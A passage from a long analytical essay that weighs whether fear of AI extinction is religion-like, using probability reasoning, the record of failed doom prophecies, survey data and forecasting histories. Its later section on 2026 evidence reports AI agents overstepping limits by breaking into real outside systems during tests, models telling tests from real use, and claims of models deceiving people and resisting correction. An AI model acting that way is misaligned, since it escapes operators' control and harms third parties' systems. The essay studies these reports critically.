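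We can't tell what motivates everyone else from a handful of well-known people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, on how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

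Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the other experts.

This is weak evidence against the causal premise, since a fear that had nothing to do with the technical arguments should be equally common among people who had never heard them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

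In another part of the survey, participants read a short text, either a warning about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This gives the critics some support, because if arguments don't change experts' minds, perhaps arguments didn't produce their beliefs. But the sceptics' opinions were as hard to change as those of the worried participants, and five minutes of reading is a poor test of how years of work might affect someone's views.

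### Starting from 10 percent

A critic can also make the more modest claim that the movement's resemblance to a religion is *some* evidence that the danger isn't real. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the chance that the movement would look religious if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would look religious if the danger were not real.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky), so no starting point is neutral. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 0.7 gives odds of 0.078, or a probability of about 7 percent. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, again with invented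 numbers.

| Chance of a religious appearance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 7% |
| 16% | 80% | 0.2 | 2% |

A ratio of about 0.7 is defensible. If the danger is imaginary, something other than evidence must explain why people believe in it. Psychological needs are a good candidate, and they tend to produce rituals and revered teachers. If the danger is real, evidence will persuade more people who have no such needs, and the movement should look a little more like an ordinary profession. But people whose fear is justified also band together and grieve, so the difference shouldn't be large.

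A critic who defends 0.2 would have to think that only about one real danger in six would attract a religious-looking movement. That is hard to reconcile with climate change, which has its own funerals and prophets, or with nuclear weapons, which inspired apocalyptic preaching.

Resemblances to religion aren't independent of one another. People who form a close community around a cause are likely to acquire founding texts, admired leaders and ceremonies together, so after the first resemblance the rest add little. Critics who count each one separately can arrive at a very low figure without noticing. If each of five resemblances multiplied the odds by 0.7, together they would multiply them by 0.17, taking the reader from 10 percent to below 2.

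The reader can also easily count the same suspicion twice. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from the word of others. The reader may have reached 10 percent partly by trusting people who now look biased. If so, the reader can correct for this by discounting their word and returning to what the remaining evidence supports, perhaps 4 percent. Applying the ratio of 0.7 as well would penalise the same bias again.

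### What a true warning would look like

Any true warning of extinction would have some features that remind people of religion. It would be total, because extinction means that everyone dies. The stakes would be higher than in any other political question, and the warning would be urgent if the danger were close. Astronomers who found a large comet heading for Earth would sound like doomsday preachers in these ways. These features are as likely in a true warning as in a false one, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and they should leave the reader's estimate at 10 percent.

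Other features are not needed in a true warning and are more common in false ones. People with good evidence can show it to others, so they have less need to rely on a leader's authority. They also have less to fear from critics, whereas a group that can't answer its critics has a motive to punish them. If a group defers to a leader and drives out dissenters, a ratio of 0.2 might be reasonable, but only for that group's claims, so obedience among some rationalists in Berkeley would be no reason to trust Hinton less.

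The most telling sign is a habit of treating every result as confirmation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI system would fail a certain safety test 60 percent of the time and a harmless one 30 percent of the time. If we start with a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, a failure raises the estimate to about 18 percent, and a pass must lower it to about 6 percent. Anyone who becomes more worried after either result, because a system that passes must be hiding something, is making an arithmetic mistake.

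Jacob Coxon's point that AI models can detect tests comes close to this mistake but doesn't have to involve it. If dangerous systems can hide what they are, they will pass more often and fail less often, which makes a pass less reassuring and a failure less alarming. A careful person therefore can't stay as alarmed by a failure as before while taking no reassurance from a pass.

Several critics say that the case for existential risk can't be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the book relies on parables, including a long story about an AI called Sable, and never lays out its premises clearly. Bareis and colleagues argue that scenarios of uncontrollable AI can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Some of the papers they reviewed describe scenarios that are not very plausible. One assumed that AI would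 develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

These are good reasons to give the weaker arguments little weight. But nobody can test a forecast of human extinction before it happens or survive to check it afterwards. This is true of both correct and foolish forecasts, so, like urgency and high stakes, it doesn't distinguish them. Readers can tell them apart by whether the forecasters also make predictions about smaller questions, such as what the next generation of systems will do, and lower their estimates when those predictions are wrong.

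### Shulman's question

Carl Shulman, who has long written about the future of AI, discussed online the belief that AI will make the economy grow far faster than it did in the industrial revolution. He granted that there have often been millenarian cults. He suggested that the argument depends on whether belief in an AI transformation has the same causes as those cults or as secular scholarly opinion, and on how large and powerful millenarian movements have been within the whole population.

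Asking what causes people to hold the belief is more useful than asking whether it looks religious, because the two kinds of cause should produce different patterns. If the belief spreads as a sect does, people will mostly get it from friends and housemates, and technical news will have little effect. If it spreads like a scholarly opinion, people will often come to it through published work, without joining a group, and support will rise or fall as results come in.

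By that test, the answer varies from person to person. Social causes very probably explain much of the belief of someone whose employer, friends and partner all share the fear. They are a poor explanation for the beliefs of most of the academics in the 2024 survey. The cult explanation also doesn't fit well with the timing of the two surges in public attention, which both followed news about AI itself.

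His remark about size deserves more attention. If a small minority in every generation expects the world to end, then a few thousand believers in California are no surprise and are almost no evidence about AI. It would be much more surprising for over half of the researchers in a large survey to take an imaginary danger seriously, because millenarian beliefs don't usually win that much support among scientists. However, scholars also form opinions for reasons unrelated to the truth, including fashion and the hope of a grant, and the researchers who answered the survey may have been more worried than those who ignored it.

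Palladium observes that popular predictions of technological apocalypse appeared only after rapid technological change became visible. Shulman similarly pointed out that the idea of accelerating progress is new and arrived along with real progress. We would expect this timing if people formed these beliefs in response to evidence, but also if technology had merely given an old fear a new subject, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

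### Debunking the disbelievers

The same method also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Most people want their lives to go on as before, and their sense that tomorrow will resemble today is usually right. But that sense would be just as strong in the last year before a catastrophe as in any other year, so on its own it doesn't indicate whether a catastrophe is coming.

AI researchers also have a more personal reason not to believe in the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, began warning about extinction in 2023. He has said he was slow to take the danger seriously partly because researchers find it hard to accept that their own work may do harm.

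In Field's survey, people working in industry gave an average rating of 3.6 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers gave it 1.6. Each group leaned towards the view that makes its own work look worthwhile. The averages are rough because the groups had only about 18 and 10 people, respectively. People may also have chosen jobs that suited opinions they already held. But a critic who thinks salaries explain the safety researchers' average has to consider whether they also explain the industry average.

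Field found that the experts' opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people control and the other treating it as an agent that may escape control. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, a journalist's essay, compares the choice between two such stories to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Although the title's criticism is only of the doomers, the comparison applies equally to people who see AI as normal technology. If temperament and training lead each side to its view, both views are open to debunking.

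Together, the two debunking arguments would leave the reader unable to take either side's word for it, with only the arguments about AI risk and the behaviour of AI systems to go on. They would not imply an even chance of catastrophe.

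## What the record of failed doom predictions shows

Critics can also argue, without appealing to psychology, that people have been wrongly predicting the end of the world for about two thousand years. This record is a good reason to distrust exact dates and vivid scenarios. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, because the answer depends heavily on which past predictions one counts.

### The case from track record

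The best version of the argument also leaves out religion. In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor describes a series of predictions of technological apocalypse that became popular after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard drew attention to "cobalt bombs", whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would end all life. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of metals and poison the planet.

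Landau-Taylor thinks such fears have a common life cycle. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which the careful ones state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these scenarios without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, although nobody has announced that the danger is over. He argues that the mistake is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

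A record of failed predictions is more useful when it shows readers where to look for the error than when it only lists embarrassing quotations. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), published three days after Jacob Coxon's posts, took the cruder approach. It grouped Coxon with Ehrlich, who said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. The hostile editorial also dropped a caveat. It opened by quoting Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", as if this were his own claim, when he was reporting what his colleagues believe.

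Ehrlich's prediction failed. Famines killed a few million people in all of the 1970s, a small fraction of the number he expected them to kill in a single year.

### From 200 failures to half a percent

Thelot cites a list of more than 200 published dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

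A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace uses such a record to estimate the chance that the next prediction will come true. It assumes that, before we see the record, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If *s* out of *n* predictions have come true, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With 200 failures and no successes, that is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

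The rule assumes that the predictions are independent, but many were not. The American evangelist Herbert Armstrong predicted four of the dates, from 1936 to 1975, and many other prophets worked from the same Bible verses. If the 200 dates amount to only 50 independent predictions, the estimate rises to 1/52, or about 2 percent.

The rule also never gives a probability of zero. Few people outside the relevant churches would give the next predicted date for the Rapture even a 0.5 percent chance, so that figure depends a good deal on the initial assumption of ignorance.

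Even if we accept the 0.5 percent figure, it doesn't support Thelot's conclusion about policy. It is roughly 25 times the chance of catastrophe, about 0.02 percent, at which the $2 trillion testing rule in the earlier example became worth its cost.

### Which predictions belong in the count

The estimate changes greatly with the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate how often a given kind of claim proves true. The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes. The seven technological apocalypses are Landau-Taylor's main examples: modern war, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The counts in the last two rows are invented.

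| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies of the end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Popular technological apocalypses | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Scientists' warnings about their own field | 10 | 4 | 42% |
| Powerful technologies that had a large accident | 10 | 9 | 83% |

Landau-Taylor's class is the closest match to existential-risk concern. Yet applying the rule to it gives 11 percent, which is in line with answers in the 2024 survey of AI researchers. He would surely reject that figure, and rightly, because seven cases are too few to outweigh the rule's starting assumption. Another standard starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 6 percent.

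Two of the seven predictions haven't clearly failed, either. The planet is still warming, and there has been no nuclear war to test the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Landau-Taylor does report evidence against that theory. Smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as high as the models predicted, and wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2017 cleared faster than expected.

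Scientists have done better when warning about their own subjects. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and it did. But Peter Wadhams, a sea ice researcher, was wrong about Arctic ice. Geoffrey Hinton belongs in this class because he is warning about his own field. Ehrlich doesn't, because he was a zoologist making predictions about harvests. Another class is dangerous technologies. Steamboats, airships, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have all had accidents that killed many people, which is a reason to expect a serious accident with AI. But neither of these two classes includes an extinction.

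A sensible way to choose which failed predictions to compare with AI forecasts is to group them by method. One early Christian prediction for the year 500 relied on the dimensions of Noah's Ark, which would have given the same date whatever was happening in the world. Its failure is almost no evidence about a forecast that starts from measurements of AI systems. *The Limits to Growth* is a fairer comparison because its forecasts, like many AI forecasts, came from a computer model of exponential trends, so critics can reasonably count its failure against those AI forecasts.

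### Nobody records the end of the world

The record of extinction predictions would contain only failures no matter how dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each face ten dangers, and each danger has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 904 planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 20 percent, about 107 will. Historians on every surviving planet will count ten false alarms out of ten, and they won't be able to tell from that count whether the chance was 1 percent or 20 percent.

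Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Someone who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely could argue that survival is evidence that the dangers were small, since survival was more than eight times as likely if they were. John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports that view. A prisoner who finds that every marksman has missed should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had killed him.

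Critics answer more simply that many failed predictions were of disasters that people would have survived. Ehrlich's famine and the exhaustion of the world's aluminium would each have left billions of people alive to record it. Baldwin's war did come, and by Landau-Taylor's estimate it killed around 7 percent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Historians can check all of these predictions, so survivorship doesn't excuse the ones that failed.

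Deciding which predictions failed requires care, though. In his commentary for CSIS, James Lewis lists among the failed panics a warning from 2019, shortly before Covid-19, that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. He counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But that is roughly the number of officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, and some other estimates are higher.

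### Disasters that people prevented

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases and later phased most of them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Someone who looked only at the outcome would count this warning as a failed prediction of doom.

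Landau-Taylor lists ozone, smog and acid rain among the problems that industry solved. He also mentions that most wealthy countries made the cleaner technology compulsory during the 1970s. Public alarm about pollution helped produce those laws, so some of the predictions he counts as failures may have failed partly because people acted on them.

Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning prevented it. The claim is most convincing when the damage had begun before the remedy arrived. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. The remedy must also have been capable of preventing the disaster. Higher-yielding crops did much to prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted, but they don't show that his warning worked, because agronomists had been developing them for years before his book appeared.

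The year-2000 computer fault is a mixed case. The fault was real, and in the 1990s it was already crashing some shops' payment systems when customers used cards that expired in 2000. But Italy started its repairs late, spent comparatively little and had few serious problems when the date arrived. That suggests that other countries could have spent less, but not that they could have skipped the repairs.

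People will have the same argument about AI if companies tighten their safety tests and nothing terrible happens. Researchers could help settle it by comparing systems that have a safeguard with similar systems that lack it, which they can do without waiting for a catastrophe.

### What believers do when the date passes

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, made the most famous claim to have averted a disaster. She believed that extraterrestrials had warned her that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

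According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned most reporters away. When no saucers came, Martin announced that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then contacted newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this change with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with the facts. Believers who can't bear to give up a belief can ease the discomfort by persuading others to share it. Many readers concluded that disproof makes believers more fervent.

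Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to Bunk, a history website. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, got her prophecy into a magazine in September 1954. The psychologists' own notes describe him pressing visiting teenagers to accept that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved.

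The researchers had also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts had gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the light. Another observer faked messages from space.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She continued to channel aliens for the rest of her life, but Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled.

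Other research counts against the book. Kelly cites studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less after their predictions failed. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he argues that collapse is the most common outcome for a group whose prophecy fails. He thinks scholars missed this partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study, so survivorship distorts this record as well. Groups that took their prophecies from a widely accepted source such as the Bible lasted better than those that relied on a leader's revelations.

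In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly paid too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also thought flaws in one study did less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly seemed to believe. Both men may be right, because Martin gave up the flood prediction but still believed in aliens. The best-known evidence that failure makes believers recruit harder no longer holds up, but what Martin did still fits the more modest claim that people can abandon a prediction and keep the worldview behind it.

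The correction also affects the rationalists. The forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had relied on the book in one of his essays about group beliefs.

### How AI forecasters have handled their dates

A sceptic might expect people who fear AI to behave like Martin, dropping each predicted date as it passes but keeping the fear. Yudkowsky's early record fits this pattern fairly well. Around 2000 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Landau-Taylor notes that he now deliberately avoids giving dates. This may honestly reflect how little anyone knows, but it also means that nobody can score his predictions.

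*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note that 2027 had been only their single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving) ranged from 2028 to 2032. A footnote had said much the same from the start, but the forecasters chose a title that emphasized 2027, and far more people read a title than a footnote.

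During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AI forecasts to later dates. After press reports about the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. At that point, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

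The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. The main reason for the change was that the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete had been doubling about every four months, faster than either man had estimated. In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

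Armstrong set new dates after the old ones had passed, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland revised theirs years in advance, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones, and gave reasons that outsiders could check. Moving a forecast earlier also means that it can be proved wrong sooner.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. They thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate, but admitted that China had not merged its AI projects under state control as the scenario described. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind, at least on the survey measure they had chosen. They may have graded themselves generously, but they published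 enough detail for a critic to regrade the predictions.

Critics had good reason to expect delays, since AI researchers had wrongly believed before that they were close to building human-level machines. But recently most forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI only an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

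Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd co-founded a careers charity within effective altruism, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he found that he had underestimated progress too. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts were warning superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

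This record weakens Landau-Taylor's objection to the word "soon", at least for AI's abilities. It doesn't test the prediction of catastrophe, because a forecaster can be right about how fast a technology will advance and wrong about its effects. Baldwin was right that bombers would devastate cities in the next war, but European civilisation survived it.

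## The reply that the comparison ignores the evidence

Most people who fear AI would rather not argue about cults and failed prophecies. They reply that their concern rests on arguments and observations that anyone can check, and that giving it a sociological label doesn't address them. An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist warned of a moral panic in which AI safety experts "pluck statistics from the ether", but also reported Yoshua Bengio's view that today's models show early signs of deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves. Because Bengio's claim is about how the models behave, the way to check it is to test them.

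The reply is only as good as the evidence behind it, which is strong for some parts of the argument and thin for others.

### The argument in four steps

In outline, the case for existential risk from loss of control runs as follows:

1. AI systems become more capable than people at most of the things that give people power, such as planning, research and persuasion.
2. Developers can't reliably give these systems the aims they intend.
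3. Companies and governments build and use the systems anyway, because they expect their rivals to do so.
4. A system with unintended aims resists correction and succeeds, so people permanently lose control.

Permanent loss of control over an AI system would already be an existential catastrophe, but predicting extinction also requires claiming that the system would kill people, on purpose or as a side effect.

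Swoboda and colleagues set out a similar argument and compare the second step to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food. For the fourth step they rely on instrumental convergence, and the subgoals they list include keeping one's present goals and staying switched on. A system might therefore resist correction, because it would be less likely to achieve its goal if people replaced that goal with another.

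Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Trends in what AI systems can do bear on the first, experiments and incidents on the second, and the conduct of companies and governments on the third. Nobody can test the fourth step directly without risking the catastrophe, so people must rely on reasoning and milder cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried reader gives the four steps probabilities of 90, 40, 80 and 35 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about 10 percent. A sceptic who agrees about the first three steps but gives the last one 1 percent gets about 0.3 percent. They disagree only about the last step, and neither can learn whether it fails from the movement's resemblance to a religion.

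### The evidence of 2026

The evidence for the first step has grown quickly. AI systems can complete increasingly long coding tasks, with the length rising rapidly, and the companies expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then exceed people's ability to understand or control the systems. The companies may be wrong about how close they are, but the signatories can see unreleased systems that outsiders can't.

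The same statement supports the third step. Its signatories described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop the means of pacing AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration regarded slowing down as a threat in itself, because it expected China to carry on. Competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down, though. OpenAI paused some of the development of its most advanced models after its agents compromised Hugging Face that summer.

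The break-outs are the best-known evidence for the second step. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covered four cases where Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

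Anthropic was assessing its own products, so the reassuring finding calls for more caution than the embarrassing one. Even if the assessment is accurate, it describes behavior milder than that of the systems in the four-step argument. The models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, with too little care about the means. That fits the definition of misalignment, but it isn't evidence of a hidden aim that conflicts with human survival.

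The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a less alarming account of the OpenAI incident. According to Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), she pointed out that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. On her account, OpenAI's security failed, but the AI was never out of control.

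Mitchell is right that better security would have prevented the incident, and her point about the off switch shows how far it was from the fourth step. But her explanation is compatible with misalignment, because weak security explains how the system was able to do what it did, but not why it behaved that way. People worried about AI could add that operators who weren't paying attention in 2026 may not be paying attention when the systems are more capable.

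According to a further Axios report in late November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

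Outsiders can't inspect these models, so for now the report is testimony. It is better testimony than a general warning because the employees described particular systems and test results that the companies could publish. The report is also evidence both for and against the third step. A company that withholds a powerful product is resisting commercial pressure, but it may still use the product for its own research.

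Evidence on the fourth step remains indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, came out in February, before the break-outs. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

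Some informed people have since become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2022, so he has not always been on the alarmed side. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how humans might lose control without a dramatic takeover. In the scenario, as Axios summarised it, agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble independent companies. This is hypothetical, but people could watch for its early stages.

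The incidents make the second step considerably harder to dismiss, but none of them shows that AI could cause human extinction, and they provide little of the evidence needed to establish the remaining steps through the fourth.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys can show whether the worry is confined to a few companies and campaigners. One of the largest, in late 2023, invited researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes its main question, on the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median among the 1,321 people who answered was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

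The same survey asked how good or bad the outcome would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In the 2024 survey, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Researchers may have become more worried between the surveys, or a different mix of people may have answered.

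The most recent survey asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as concern about jobs, so we can't tell from this how many of them fear extinction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a fringe wants a slowdown.

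Interviews with a smaller group provide evidence about the reasons behind the worry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. That difference could come from what the company researchers had seen at work or from their enthusiasm.

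Other results favour the sceptics. In one survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named an existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. A researcher can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and worry more about disinformation, which is already here. But the contrast between researchers' estimates and their worries also suggests that some people give estimates in surveys without much thought.

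The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 percent. It asked others how likely AI advances were to cause the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5 percent, even though this broader possibility includes the first and so can't be less probable. Because different people answered the two questions, no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but estimates that change this much with the wording are not measurements of the risk.

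No one has a track record at predicting extinction. AI experts have recently underestimated how fast the technology would advance, but we can't infer from that whether they underestimate or overestimate its consequences. The surveys show that a great many people who understand AI take the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is.

### Sceptics who engage with the evidence

Critics of the probabilities have a good case. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent sounds scientific, as though he knew something that others don't, but has no data behind it. Ball wrote that the figure seemed "plucked out of thin air" and complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at it. He was equally dismissive of AI leaders' hopeful forecasts, such as the prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could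 eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball thought Hubinger and Coxon were sincere, but he objected that journalists treated the pair's jobs as proof that they knew the answer.

A defender can concede nearly all of this. Hubinger's number expresses how strongly he believes something, and his job doesn't make it a measurement. But someone who rejects a safety rule as a waste of money is also judging the risk, with no more data on extinction than Hubinger has. The useful response to a figure without data is to ask for the reasoning behind it.

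Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave their own reasoning in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine in 2023. They accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence was possible and asked how it could wipe people out. One species drives another to extinction, they wrote, by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the environment. Intelligence isn't the deciding factor, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill off many animals more intelligent than plants.

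They argued that AI can't do any of the three by itself. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would recognise this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It can't hunt people unless someone gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. An AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation were all automated. That would take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software. Each stage would also be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

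This is a serious argument because a purely digital system would have to overcome a physical obstacle, which makes sudden extinction soon after the arrival of superintelligence much less plausible. The argument is weaker against a slower loss of control. A system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge, and it might not need them for ever. It could also pay people to do physical work, as the agents in Dean Ball's scenario might. Richards and colleagues considered whether an AI might manipulate people into building things for it, and recommended training and software like those used against email scams. Those measures seem a modest defence against a system that is better than people at almost everything.

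The checkpoints help only if people notice them and stop. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and even a government that recognised a checkpoint might not want to stop alone. However, OpenAI did pause some of its work after the Hugging Face incident, so checkpoints sometimes work. The disagreement is about how often they would work under pressure.

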